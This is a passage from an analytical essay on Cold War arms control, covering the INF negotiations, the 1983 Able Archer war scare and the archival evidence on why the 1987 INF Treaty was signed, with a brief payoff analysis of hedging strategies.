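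Reagan may well have been serious about the proposal. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker 2021) describes an emerging view among historians that he consistently wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. In January 1982 he wrote in his diary that even one nuclear missile in Europe was too many. The proposal suited both Weinberger, who wanted an offer Moscow would refuse, and Reagan, who apparently wanted one it would accept.

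### The talks in Geneva

Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, began negotiating in Geneva on 30 November 1981. They soon disagreed about which weapons to count. The Soviet Union wanted the Western total to include aircraft and British and French nuclear forces, although Soviet leaders had told Schmidt in July 1980 that British and French weapons would not be part of the talks. Washington wanted to limit only American and Soviet missiles, and to count SS-20s in Asia as well, because their crews could move them back to Europe.

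The main proposals up to the end of 1983 would have had these results:

| Proposal | Soviet forces | New American missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Brezhnev, October 1979 | Fewer medium-range weapons in the western Soviet Union | None |
| Reagan, November 1981 | No SS-20s, SS-4s or SS-5s | None |
| Soviet position in Geneva | Up to 300 missiles and aircraft, with British and French forces counted on the Western side | None |
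| "Walk in the woods", July 1982 | Far fewer SS-20s | Cruise missiles only |
| Reagan, spring 1983 | Warheads cut to the American level worldwide | Substantially fewer than 572 |

In July 1982, Nitze tried to break the deadlock by taking Kvitsinsky on the "walk in the woods" outside Geneva. They read four papers that Nitze had prepared, the last of which listed 15 elements of a possible compromise. The Soviet Union would sharply reduce its SS-20s, and the United States would give up the Pershing II but keep some cruise missiles. Nitze had not cleared the papers with the White House or the State Department.

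Richard Boverie, a National Security Council official, saw some promise in the plan but warned that Nitze had gone "far beyond his instructions". Boverie also thought Nitze might have undermined the zero proposal by showing that Washington would consider less. According to Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker*, Nitze thought the Pershing IIs were worth sacrificing. They could not reach Moscow, and other American missiles already covered the targets they could hit. Weinberger and his aide Richard Perle persuaded Reagan to keep the Pershing IIs.

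Moscow rejected the compromise too. Time magazine suggested that Soviet leaders probably expected to do better by holding out for no American missiles. This was a journalist's inference, but it fits the other Soviet proposals, all of which would have left NATO without new missiles. If Soviet leaders thought Western voters might block the missiles anyway, they had little reason to accept some of them.

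### The protests and the vote in Bonn

The missiles provoked mass demonstrations in Western Europe. In West Germany, protesters ranged from communist groups to conservative Catholics, and the dispute helped bring down Schmidt's coalition in 1982. That June, 500,000 people, by police estimate, rallied in New York for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Vigil finds the same anxiety in "99 Luftballons", a West German song in which stray balloons set off a nuclear war. It topped charts across Europe in 1983.

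The Pershing II caused alarm partly because of its speed. Soviet officials and Western peace groups said it would arrive in five to eight minutes, leaving almost no time to check for a false alarm. NATO experts estimated 15 to 20 minutes. Gassert and colleagues attribute the difference to the Warsaw Pact's weaker surveillance, which needed about ten minutes to confirm a launch. Even by NATO's estimate, Soviet leaders would have had only roughly five to ten minutes to decide, so the protesters' warning was reasonable even if their flight time was too short.

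The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, tried to infiltrate the European peace movements, but *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984* describes these movements as indigenous. Early Dutch and Danish objections show that some allied governments also had doubts. Opponents of the missiles failed to stop deployment in 1983 but had more success with the negotiating track. Dutch and West German Social Democrats had considered a zero option before Reagan proposed one.

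Schmidt's successor, Helmut Kohl, supported the deployment. Time reported that his government kept the exact Pershing II sites secret to head off protests. It predicted that the other host countries would almost certainly back out if West Germany did, and NATO's secretary general, Joseph Luns, called Germany "crucial". The requirement that several countries share the missiles had reassured Bonn in 1979, but it also meant that one parliament could undo the whole plan.

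By spring 1983 Reagan had concluded that the Soviet Union would not compromise until the missiles were in Europe. He offered an interim agreement that would allow both sides an equal number of missiles above zero, which also gave European governments something to show their voters. In November, days before the West German parliament voted on the deployment, Soviet ambassadors delivered letters in five allied capitals claiming that Nitze had proposed cutting SS-20s in Europe to 120 in exchange for canceling the entire NATO deployment. Time's *A Soviet Walkout* describes the letters as a misleading account of an offer that Washington had just told Nitze to reject, and says they could have confused the parliament.

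West Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, approved the deployment on 22 November, and the Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks the next day. Nitze replied that the American schedule had never been secret, and that the Soviet Union had increased its SS-20s from 140 to 360 since NATO's decision. Each missile carried three warheads, so the total rose from 420 warheads to 1,080. The threat of new NATO missiles had not stopped the Soviet buildup, although it is impossible to know how many SS-20s Moscow would have deployed without that threat.

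## The 1983 war scare in intelligence and military records

In early November 1983, shortly before the first Pershing II missiles reached West Germany, NATO headquarters staff rehearsed the start of a nuclear war. During the exercise, called Able Archer 83, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Some writers conclude that Moscow feared a real attack and that the world came close to nuclear war by accident. Others find no sign that Soviet leaders paid the exercise any attention. The dispute matters for judging hedges because an arming track can frighten a rival into a mistake, a risk that defense budgets don't include.

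### RYaN and the search for signs of attack

In 1981 the KGB, then run by Yuri Andropov, began a program to detect preparations for a Western surprise attack. It was called RYaN, a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack." Andropov became Soviet leader in November 1982. The most senior Soviet commanders had lived through the German invasion of 1941, which caught their country unprepared, and they did not want to be surprised again.

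In February 1983 the KGB sent some of its foreign posts a list of warning signs. According to *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020), which draws on East European archives, the signs included unusually full parking lots, large blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums closing so that staff could move treasures to safety.

KGB scientists were also trying to build a computer system that could weigh all these signs together, but it was far from ready. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The final list of 292 indicators wasn't ready until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spies, called the project a "burdensome waste of time".

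The computer was unfinished in November 1983, so it could hardly have raised an alarm, but KGB officers abroad were already collecting the information. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that officers had to pass on alarming information even if they doubted it. The program could therefore produce alarming reports even if few of the officers writing them were afraid. Gordievsky himself did not believe that an attack was coming, but he thought that the London post's reports that summer might have added to the alarm in Moscow.

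### Why eight minutes mattered

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, estimated how much warning Soviet leaders would have had of an American missile attack. New radars and satellites had improved their warning of American long-range missiles, but the Pershing II threatened to undo that gain.

| Attacking missile | Warning before the improvements | Warning by late 1983 |
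|---|---|---|
| From American silos | about 13 minutes | about 30 minutes |
| From American submarines | 5 to 15 minutes | a little over 15 minutes |
| Pershing II | not yet deployed | about 8 minutes, by Soviet calculations |

In that time Soviet leaders would have had to confirm the attack, agree on a response and send out orders. The board believed that with so little time only the party leader and the defense minister could authorize a launch. Andropov, the party leader, was gravely ill and had not appeared in public since August. Most missiles in silos could launch within minutes, but no bombers stood ready on runways and fewer than a fifth of the missile submarines were at sea. Soviet planners therefore relied on missiles that might be destroyed unless they were launched before the American warheads landed.

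The Pershing II could not reach Moscow, but Warsaw Pact sources put its range at 2,500 kilometers, about 700 more than the true figure. A CIA report that stayed secret for decades described the missile as giving the Soviets "an additional incentive to launch a preemptive massed nuclear strike" once NATO seemed about to use nuclear weapons.

No Pershing II missiles were in place during Able Archer, because West Germany's parliament had not yet approved the deployment. The missile's speed explains why Soviet planners worried about future crises better than it explains why their aircraft went on alert that month.

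### Able Archer 83 day by day

U.S.-Soviet relations were already bad. In March 1983 Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a plan for defenses against nuclear missiles. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. On 26 September a Soviet warning satellite gave a false alarm of a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be false, and the General Staff accepted his judgment at once. In late October American troops invaded Grenada, a Caribbean island whose communist rulers had just killed its prime minister.

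Able Archer was an annual command-post exercise, in which headquarters practiced making decisions and sending messages, with few troops involved. It concluded Autumn Forge, a much larger series of exercises that moved troops. In the 1983 script, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe led NATO to use nuclear weapons, first on a few East European cities and then in an all-out attack.

The exercise had some new features that year. According to a March 1984 British intelligence account quoted by the National Security Archive (2025), NATO substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. The exercise also simulated every step from normal readiness to general alert, whereas earlier ones had started at general alert. The advisory board learned that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

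The details of the Soviet alert come mainly from *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989), by Leonard Perroots, who was intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe during the exercise.

- **2 November:** The exercise began, according to the British account. That evening the fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness, which could have meant at least 108 aircraft.
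- **3 November:** Perroots gives this as the first day of the exercise. NATO's simulated forces moved to an alert level called State Orange. Soviet air units facing central Europe had secretly stopped their normal flying.
- **4 November:** In the script, Soviet troops crossed into West Germany. That night the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, reported the real alert in East Germany.
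- **5 November:** Perroots read the report. His commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether to raise the readiness of real American aircraft, and Perroots advised waiting.
- **7 November:** The Soviet Union celebrated the anniversary of the 1917 revolution without Andropov, who was too ill to attend.
- **8 or 9 November:** By Gordievsky's later account, an urgent telegram told KGB posts of an alert at American bases.
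- **9 November:** The Soviet alert ended, according to Miles. At about this time, American photographs showed fully armed fighters on air defense alert at an East German base.
- **11 November:** The exercise ended.

The fullest American report on the alert came on 2 December, three weeks after the exercise. According to the report, Marshal Kutakhov, the chief of the Soviet air forces, had also put the 4th Air Army in Poland on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

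Miles writes that the White House kept Reagan and other senior officials out of Able Archer to show that the exercise was only a rehearsal. The source is a 1989 interview with Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser in 1983. But when the advisory board asked McFarlane about the exercise, he was surprised and could not remember hearing about it. The White House may have taken this precaution, but McFarlane's memory is weak evidence that it did.

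### How the evidence emerged

Gordievsky's reports reached American officials through Britain. By spring 1984 British officials were worried enough that their ambassador raised the matter at the State Department. The department's intelligence bureau thought Moscow was running a propaganda campaign, and the official who prepared the American side for the meeting tried to "discourage the British".

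In May 1984 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate written by Fritz Ermarth, their senior officer for Soviet affairs. The agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation" and were talking of war to discredit American policy and encourage peace movements. Because only selected Soviet air units had gone on alert, the agencies inferred that Moscow had not expected an attack. Much later in the text, they admitted that the talk might reflect a genuine Soviet worry.

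A month later the CIA director, William Casey, sent Reagan a less reassuring memorandum from the government's warning staff. Casey pointed out that several Soviet measures required sacrifices. For example, the army had stopped sending trucks to help with the harvest, which put food supplies at risk. These sacrifices made the fear look more genuine, because a government that only wants to sound frightened can do so with smaller ones.

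Gordievsky escaped to Britain in 1985 and gave a fuller account, which included KGB documents. The public first read about Able Archer in a 1988 book based on his recollections, and he described it again in his own books. Miles counts four such books and treats them all as one man's recollections. Gordievsky's documents confirm that RYaN existed, but none connects it to Able Archer.

Perroots became head of the Defense Intelligence Agency and raised the matter again on 9 January 1989, as he was retiring. By then he had Gordievsky's account and the late report from Poland. He wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given in 1983 if he had known what he learned later. He pointed out that Gordievsky had known nothing about the military alert. Perroots's evidence and Gordievsky's therefore came from separate sources, and neither shows that the KGB's warnings caused the air force's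 alert.

Two officials, replying for the CIA, said the memorandum contained no new data that would change earlier judgments of Soviet strategy. But they described the Soviet alert as "abnormally high" and accepted that another officer in Perroots's position might have raised American readiness, with "serious escalatory consequences".

The advisory board then spent a year on the question and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It reported in February 1990 that American actions in 1983 might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It found that some Soviet leaders probably came to believe that American superiority could lead to a surprise attack. But the board called its account a "plausible interpretation" of incomplete evidence, and it could not use the East European archives that opened later.

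The board's main complaint was that analysts had settled on one explanation. It wanted them to set out each plausible explanation and estimate both its likelihood and the harm if the government wrongly rejected it. By this reasoning, an explanation with a one-in-ten chance of being right should influence policy more than one with a nine-in-ten chance if wrongly rejecting it would do more than nine times as much harm as wrongly rejecting the other. This resembles the case for a hedge, and it doesn't require deciding first whether the Soviet fear was real.

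The board's report became public in October 2015 after a 12-year effort by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. In February 2021 the State Department (2021) printed Perroots's memorandum and the CIA's reply in its official history of American foreign policy. Its editors concluded that the Soviet forces had "unquestionably" reacted differently than they had to earlier exercises, but that the reason was unclear.

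The volume disappeared from the department's website in 2022, which officials attributed to technical problems. It returned in January 2025 without the 15 pages containing these documents, according to The Daily Beast's *State Department Deletes Records About Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*. The National Security Archive had meanwhile sued the CIA for the original memorandum and lost. The judge held that the CIA had not been properly involved in the State Department's disclosure, and an appeals court agreed in 2024. The department cited these rulings to explain the deletion, although the appeals court had said nothing about removing pages already public.

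On 14 November 2025 the Archive published the missing pages, along with a previously unpublished CIA report on the Pershing II's effects. In that report, CIA analysts wrote that they did not know how far the scare reflected "a real fear of imminent nuclear war". The deletion made the official history less complete but gave no reason to doubt the missing documents, which historians had by then been arguing over for more than four years.

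### The case that no scare reached the leadership

Miles argues that American intelligence files cannot prove what Soviet leaders believed, and that East-bloc records suggest calm. East Germany's defense minister, Heinz Hoffmann, told the country's leader that the exercise would follow the pattern of previous years. An East German military overview described the nuclear scenario in advance and said it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. Czechoslovak military intelligence later devoted little more than a page to Able Archer.

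The Soviet leadership's calendar supports the same conclusion. The Politburo, the committee that ran the country, held an emergency meeting on 2 September about the South Korean airliner. At its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic business. On 24 November it briefly discussed foreign policy and decided not to shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace. Andropov might have held secret talks at his sickbed, but his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits.

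Many Soviet officials later denied there had been a scare. Andrian Danilevich, an adviser on nuclear doctrine to the General Staff, remembered "a period of great tension" but said nobody had believed in an immediate threat. Another General Staff officer said the Soviet military monitored NATO's nuclear communications and expected to recognize a real order to launch. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles 2021), a reply to press coverage of the State Department volume, also quotes a senior Kremlin aide, Andrei Aleksandrov-Agentov, who said of the government's warnings about American missiles, "we scared our own people."

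These sources are valuable, but some cover less than they appear to. Hoffmann gave his briefing on 14 September, seven weeks before the exercise, so it shows what East Germany expected, not how Soviet commanders reacted in November. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, and Miles calls the East European files an "imperfect substitute". Officials interviewed years later also had reasons to play down any panic, since they might not have wanted to admit misreading an exercise.

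Some contrary evidence comes from the Soviet military. In February 1984 a confidential military journal published a Soviet colonel's analysis of NATO's 1983 exercises. The colonel wrote that it had been "difficult to catch the difference" between training and preparation for large-scale aggression. His analysis is closer to the Soviet command than anything in the American files. But it covers a whole year of exercises, and officers writing in a military journal have their own reasons to stress the enemy's strength.

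### Fear, alerts and talk of striking first

The best-supported claim is that some Soviet forces went on unusual alert. Signals intelligence recorded it in two countries, and Soviet veterans have admitted that some military districts took extra measures. The extent of the alert is less certain. In *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, Jones and Hoffman write that aircraft in East Germany were loaded with nuclear bombs. Perroots made a weaker claim. One squadron there had asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of a weight and balance problem, and his analysts inferred that it was carrying weapons it had never loaded before. Miles reasonably replies that this does not prove the weapons were nuclear, but his 2021 article does not address the December report about nuclear preparations in Poland.

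Like the 1984 estimate, Miles treats the alert's small scale as evidence of calm. The board objected that analysts had assumed units they knew nothing about were at normal readiness. American intelligence had, after all, taken about a week to notice that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying. Miles also argues that frightened commanders would not have ended the alert on 9 November, just as the exercise reached nuclear use. But elsewhere in the same study he dates the nuclear phase from 7 November, and the photographs of armed fighters were taken around 9 November, so the timing is too uncertain to prove much.

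Some Soviet officers probably feared an American attack, but most of the evidence is of worry about the coming years. In January 1984 Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, judged that Soviet leaders were "not overly nervous" about an immediate clash but very nervous about the military balance five to ten years ahead. The claim that KGB headquarters feared an attack during Able Archer depends heavily on Gordievsky's telegram, which nobody has found in an archive. In a later interview, Gordievsky himself called the exercise "not a cause of urgent concern".

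The evidence that Soviet leaders considered striking first is much weaker. Soviet doctrine favored a massive first blow if NATO was about to use nuclear weapons, but that doctrine does not show that anyone thought NATO was about to do so. The board cited one intelligence report that many officials in the Andropov years had discussed a desperate preemptive strike to "level the playing field". It also judged that at least some Soviet forces were preparing to "preempt or counterattack" if NATO struck under cover of the exercise. Neither statement shows that the Politburo considered the idea, and its known records from that November do not mention it.

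Perroots asked what would have happened if he had advised Minter to raise the American alert. Intelligence files can show what the Soviet air force did and when Washington learned of it, but explaining why Kutakhov gave the order would require records from his own headquarters. Even with those records, nobody could know how he would have reacted to American bombers going on alert across the border. The evidence shows that one officer had to make a potentially dangerous decision with incomplete information. It does not support the popular claim that Moscow was about to launch.

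### What Reagan took from it

Reagan's diary is the best evidence that the scare affected him. On 18 November 1983 he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should tell them it had no intention of attacking, without being "soft on them". He and Shultz were planning a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that in autumn 1983 he realized many Soviet officials feared an American first strike.

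McFarlane remembered it differently, telling an intelligence official in December 1988 that Reagan thought Soviet leaders were either strangely paranoid or faking fear to intimidate him, and that he should ignore it in either case. By this account, Reagan had always meant to build up American strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second, and his conciliatory speech of January 1984 was a "natural step" in that plan.

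The National Security Archive reads Reagan's diary as contradicting McFarlane, and the diary is the better source on Reagan's attitude because he wrote it at the time. But it does not show that the scare led him to negotiate. By spring 1983 he had already offered the Soviet Union a compromise on missiles in Europe, and Shultz had been urging him since January to keep talking.

Able Archer itself is an even less likely cause. Neither the diary entry nor the president's daily intelligence briefings mentioned it. Washington received the report on Poland two weeks after Reagan wrote the entry, and Casey's memorandum came after the January speech. Soviet talk of war, and perhaps a television film about nuclear war that had left Reagan "greatly depressed" in October, may have persuaded him to offer more reassurance, but he had decided to negotiate before any of this.

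### Adding the risk of accident to the payoff table

The hypothetical scores in the opening example left out the risk of accidental war. Suppose arming brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would lower a policy's score by 1,000 points. That risk lowers the average score of each policy that includes arming by one point, whether or not the rival is sincere.

| Policy | Rival sincere | Rival insincere |
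|---|---|---|
| Arm only | 2 | 3 |
| Restrain only | 9 | 0 |
| Hedge | 6 | 2 |

With *p* again the chance that the rival is sincere, the expected scores become:

- Arm only: 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*
- Restrain only: 9*p*
- Hedge: 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 4*p*

The hedge still beats arming alone when *p* is above 0.2, because the payoffs of both fell by the same amount. But it now beats restraint only when *p* is below 0.4, down from 0.6. A government that sees an even chance that its rival is sincere would have chosen the hedge before, by 5 points to 4.5, but should now choose restraint, by 4.5 to 4.

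The records from 1983 suggest that the risk of an accident was above zero, but they give no way to calculate it, so nobody can say whether one point is the right amount to subtract. The example also assumes that talks don't make an accident less likely. If they halved the risk, the hedge would lose only half a point and would be the best policy for any *p* between 0.1 and 0.5.

The Geneva talks were unlikely to keep either side from misreading an exercise, because they dealt with the number of missiles. By March 1984 some American officials thought it wise to warn Moscow before future nuclear exercises. Such a warning would have taken little effort and required neither side to give up a weapon. Crisis channels for AI are attractive for the same reasons.

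## Why the 1987 missile treaty was signed, according to the archives

Four years after Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks on limiting missiles, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy those missiles. Soviet papers that have since become available partly support the view of many former American officials that Moscow came to terms because NATO carried out its threat. Gorbachev did want the Pershing IIs gone, but he made a crucial concession when Reagan looked weak, and the adviser who pressed him to make it relied mainly on arguments about American politics.

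### Who ordered the SS-20

In 2009 Burr noted that nobody had yet documented the Soviet decisions to build and deploy the SS-20. The best substitute is a Pentagon contractor's interviews with former Soviet officials around the end of the Cold War. A. S. Kalashnikov, a missile tester, said the SS-20 replaced obsolete medium-range missiles and offered a chance to get a mobile one by reusing part of a longer-range design. Danilevich, the General Staff adviser, called it a breakthrough that let Moscow "hold all of Europe hostage". Burr suspects that Danilevich was exaggerating in hindsight. Danilevich also admitted that Soviet planners had not foreseen some of the consequences.

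Katayev told the same interviewers that a few party secretaries responsible for defense and the arms industry had made the decision with the defense minister. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* reports his claim that these officials consulted no experts and that the missile designers and factories pushed hard for it. The General Staff's own researchers had meanwhile grown doubtful about nuclear war in Europe. Soviet doctrine called for advances of 150 kilometers a day, but studies in 1968 and 1972 found that troops could not advance even 50 on a nuclear battlefield, and that most would die of radiation poisoning.

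A harsher reading, based on East German party records and speeches to Warsaw Pact commanders, is that Moscow wanted to be able to strike Western Europe first and promoted détente to weaken resistance. Such speeches are good evidence of how Soviet marshals planned to fight, but weaker evidence of why Moscow ordered the SS-20. On the available evidence, the missile began as routine modernization that nobody examined for its political effects, but it still gave Moscow a real means of intimidation.

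NATO was therefore right in 1979 about what the missile could do, but probably wrong about why the Soviets deployed it. West German officials feared the same capability that Danilevich later described. The White House's David Aaron called separating America's defense from Europe's a Soviet "goal", but the interviews do not confirm that this was the purpose. In October 1986 Andrei Gromyko, who had been foreign minister when the deployment began, told the Politburo that the deployment had been "a major error in our European policy", according to minutes that National Review quotes from *Der Spiegel*. His remark would fit either a careless modernization or a failed attempt at intimidation.

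### Back to Geneva, then Reykjavik

The Soviet Union first responded to NATO's deployment with more missiles. Wentker recounts in *The German Democratic Republic, Gorbachev, and the INF Treaty* that in 1983 it decided to station shorter-range SS-12s and SS-23s in East Germany. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later wrote that "Reagan's belligerence backfired", because Moscow prepared for a long confrontation instead of making new proposals.

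The first change came in November 1984. Days after Reagan's reelection, Konstantin Chernenko, who had succeeded Andropov that February, wrote to propose new talks. In January 1985 Shultz and Gromyko agreed to negotiate in parallel on long-range weapons, intermediate-range missiles and space weapons. Kieninger credits the NATO deployment, which Shultz called "the Pershing moment", with bringing the Soviets back to negotiations. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, credits the prospect of four more years of Reagan. The Soviets also wanted to stop the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for defenses against nuclear missiles. They had proposed talks on antisatellite weapons the previous summer, and in Geneva they concentrated on banning weapons in space.

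Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, as the talks began. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, starting with deep cuts in long-range weapons and the removal of all medium-range missiles from Europe. The plan came from the Soviet General Staff, where Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and a few colleagues had been secretly working on it since the previous spring. According to Gorbachev's spokesman, the drafters thought the United States would almost certainly refuse, just as Weinberger had thought Moscow would refuse the zero option. One Soviet general recalled Akhromeyev's reasoning that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union could make full use of its advantage in conventional forces. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously than its drafters did, and because the General Staff had written it, the military found it hard to oppose deep cuts later.

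Reagan also took the proposal seriously. "We'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down," he wrote in his diary. But the Pentagon and most of the allies opposed abolition, and his formal reply in February dealt only with intermediate-range missiles.

By August 1986 Gorbachev was frustrated with the slow talks in Geneva and wanted a quick meeting with Reagan. Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* traces the planning through Katayev's papers. Akhromeyev and two diplomats drafted cautious instructions that began with nuclear tests and space weapons. Gorbachev's foreign policy aide, Anatoly Chernyaev, advised him to start with large cuts instead, offer to remove all medium-range missiles from Europe, and stop demanding that the West count British and French forces. Gorbachev rejected the draft and took most of Chernyaev's advice. He told the Politburo that otherwise "we will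 be drawn into an arms race that is beyond our strength".

American officials expected much less. Shultz told Reagan that the meeting would mainly prepare for a later summit, and a White House expert predicted that Gorbachev would be "coy" even about that.

When Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October, they provisionally agreed to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe. The Soviet Union could keep 100 warheads on such missiles in Asia, and the United States could keep 100 on its own territory. But Gorbachev would accept this only as part of a package that also confined work on space-based defenses to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused that limit, and the summit ended without an agreement. The National Security Archive (2006) has published the American and Soviet transcripts side by side and found no direct contradictions, so there is little doubt about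 what the two men said.

### Separating the missiles from missile defense

In February 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including Kissinger, visited Moscow and argued that each weapons issue needed its own negotiation. On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, made the same case in a memorandum. The next day the Politburo agreed to "untie the package" and negotiate separately on intermediate-range missiles.

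The National Security Archive (2019) calls this memorandum the most powerful argument for the decision. Yakovlev wrote that the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had badly weakened Reagan and that right-wing officials dominated the administration, so only a major new initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing after a long pause, and Yakovlev argued that a bold offer would limit the damage to its image in Europe. Surprisingly, he did not base his case on Soviet security or SDI.

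Gorbachev had also become less afraid of SDI. Velikhov and other Soviet scientists doubted it would ever work, and Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, publicly urged him not to let it block other agreements.

The concession that angered the Soviet military most came in April, when Shultz visited Moscow. He wanted the treaty to cover shorter-range missiles too, including the SS-23, which the Soviets called the Oka. They had tested it to only 400 kilometers, below the treaty's planned lower limit of 500. Shultz said that if the Oka stayed, the United States would have to deploy similar missiles in Europe. Gorbachev agreed to give it up. According to Akhromeyev, Gorbachev and Shevardnadze deliberately kept him out of the room until the subject had changed. Two days later Gorbachev told the Politburo that the conversation had been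 "good but empty" and did not mention the concession. He told them about it only in July, after NATO had agreed to give up shorter-range missiles as well.

Defense Minister Sergei Sokolov called the decision a "state crime". Then, in late May, a West German teenager flew a small plane through Soviet air defenses and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with a more loyal general.

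The military's complaint was weaker than it looked. Savranskaya and Blanton found an official paper from October 1987 that states a modified Oka could fly up to 600 kilometers and recommends not telling the Americans. Shultz's demand therefore covered a missile that could probably have exceeded the range limit if modified, although the treaty text would not have covered it.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, at a time that Nancy Reagan's astrologer had chosen.

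### What the treaty destroyed and how inspectors checked

The treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers covered conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones. Weinberger had wanted to keep some conventional ones, but Reagan overruled him. By the deadline of 1 June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles:

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
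|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The Soviet total included 239 Okas. Viktor Litovkin, a military journalist, told VOA (2019) that he had seen Soviet engineers destroy their missiles with tears in their eyes.

A complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling because finding a single missile proves a violation, without inspectors having to count the rest. The two governments first exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bases. Inspectors visited the bases to confirm the lists, watched the destruction, and could return at short notice to check that nobody had brought missiles back. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The Americans went to the plant at Votkinsk in the Urals, which had made the SS-20 and still made a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage.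 The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency to do this work.

Moscow had refused intrusive inspection for decades, so its change of position surprised the Americans. In March 1987 the two sides began to discuss inspections at any time and place, and the Soviets were soon offering more access than Washington wanted to give in return. At the December summit, during talks on long-range weapons, Akhromeyev offered to let inspectors count the bombs on each bomber, and Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that."

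The inspections let the United States sign while Americans still disagreed about Gorbachev. Two weeks before the signing, Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, wrote that Gorbachev's reforms were only a "breathing space" before Soviet power grew again. He predicted that Moscow would accept only cuts that "protect existing Soviet advantages". Kissinger, Nixon and other critics warned that the treaty would leave Western Europe facing superior Soviet conventional forces, an outcome Akhromeyev reportedly had in mind in 1986. Gates was wrong about Gorbachev, but the treaty would have removed the SS-20s even if he had been right.

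### NATO's missiles as the cause

Kieninger follows Shultz in arguing that an arms buildup had to come before the treaty, because Moscow would not reduce its SS-20s while NATO had nothing comparable. Once the Pershing IIs were in place, the Soviet Union could no longer hope that protesters would stop the deployment, and it could gain the missiles' removal by giving up its own. Granieri, in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, calls the treaty "a natural culmination of the Reagan defense buildup" and thinks Reagan saw rearming and disarming as one strategy from the start. But he also considers the political openings of 1986 and 1987 essential and doubts that Reagan's long-term plan would have been enough without them.

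If deployment forced the deal, Soviet leaders' private papers should show that they mainly wanted the American missiles removed and that they made concessions because NATO stood firm. There is good evidence for the first point. While preparing for a summit, Gorbachev called the Pershing IIs "a gun pressed to our temple". Savranskaya and Blanton write that the Soviet military, though angry about losing the Oka missile, supported the treaty because it removed the weapons most likely to turn a local conflict into a general nuclear war.

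There is less evidence that NATO's firmness led to the treaty. Yakovlev recommended concessions on the grounds that Reagan was weak and would soon leave office, which is nearly the opposite of what bargaining from strength predicts. The long delay also weakens the case for a link. More than three years passed between the first deployments and the decision to untie the package, and Moscow refused to talk at all for the first of those years.

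### Gorbachev and the Soviet economy

Savranskaya and Blanton see the treaty as the logical result of a change in Soviet thinking that began among military planners before 1985 and that Gorbachev took much further. He accepted unequal cuts because he saw them as a first step toward a world without nuclear weapons and a partnership with the United States. He also thought the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy.

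The minutes show Gorbachev arguing from economics, overruling his generals, and conceding more than the other side's weapons required, as we would expect of a leader with such views. Before Reykjavik, he said the arms race was "overloading our economy" and that a second one would finish the Soviet Union. In his diary, Chernyaev credited Gorbachev with recognizing that "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". In July 1987 Gorbachev told the Politburo that even disproportionate cuts would be justified if they cleared nuclear weapons from Europe.

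The economic argument needs qualifying, because the treaty gave little quick relief from the new race in space and long-range weapons that worried Gorbachev. The Soviet Union had already paid for the missiles it destroyed, and destroying the Okas was expensive. Gorbachev's fear of another arms race was also partly a fear of American spending, so people who credit Reagan's buildup can reasonably cite some of this evidence.

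The surviving papers may also exaggerate Gorbachev's role. Many come from his ally Chernyaev, while the General Staff's archives remain closed. Any studies by Soviet officers arguing that the Pershing II made a deal urgent would be in those archives.

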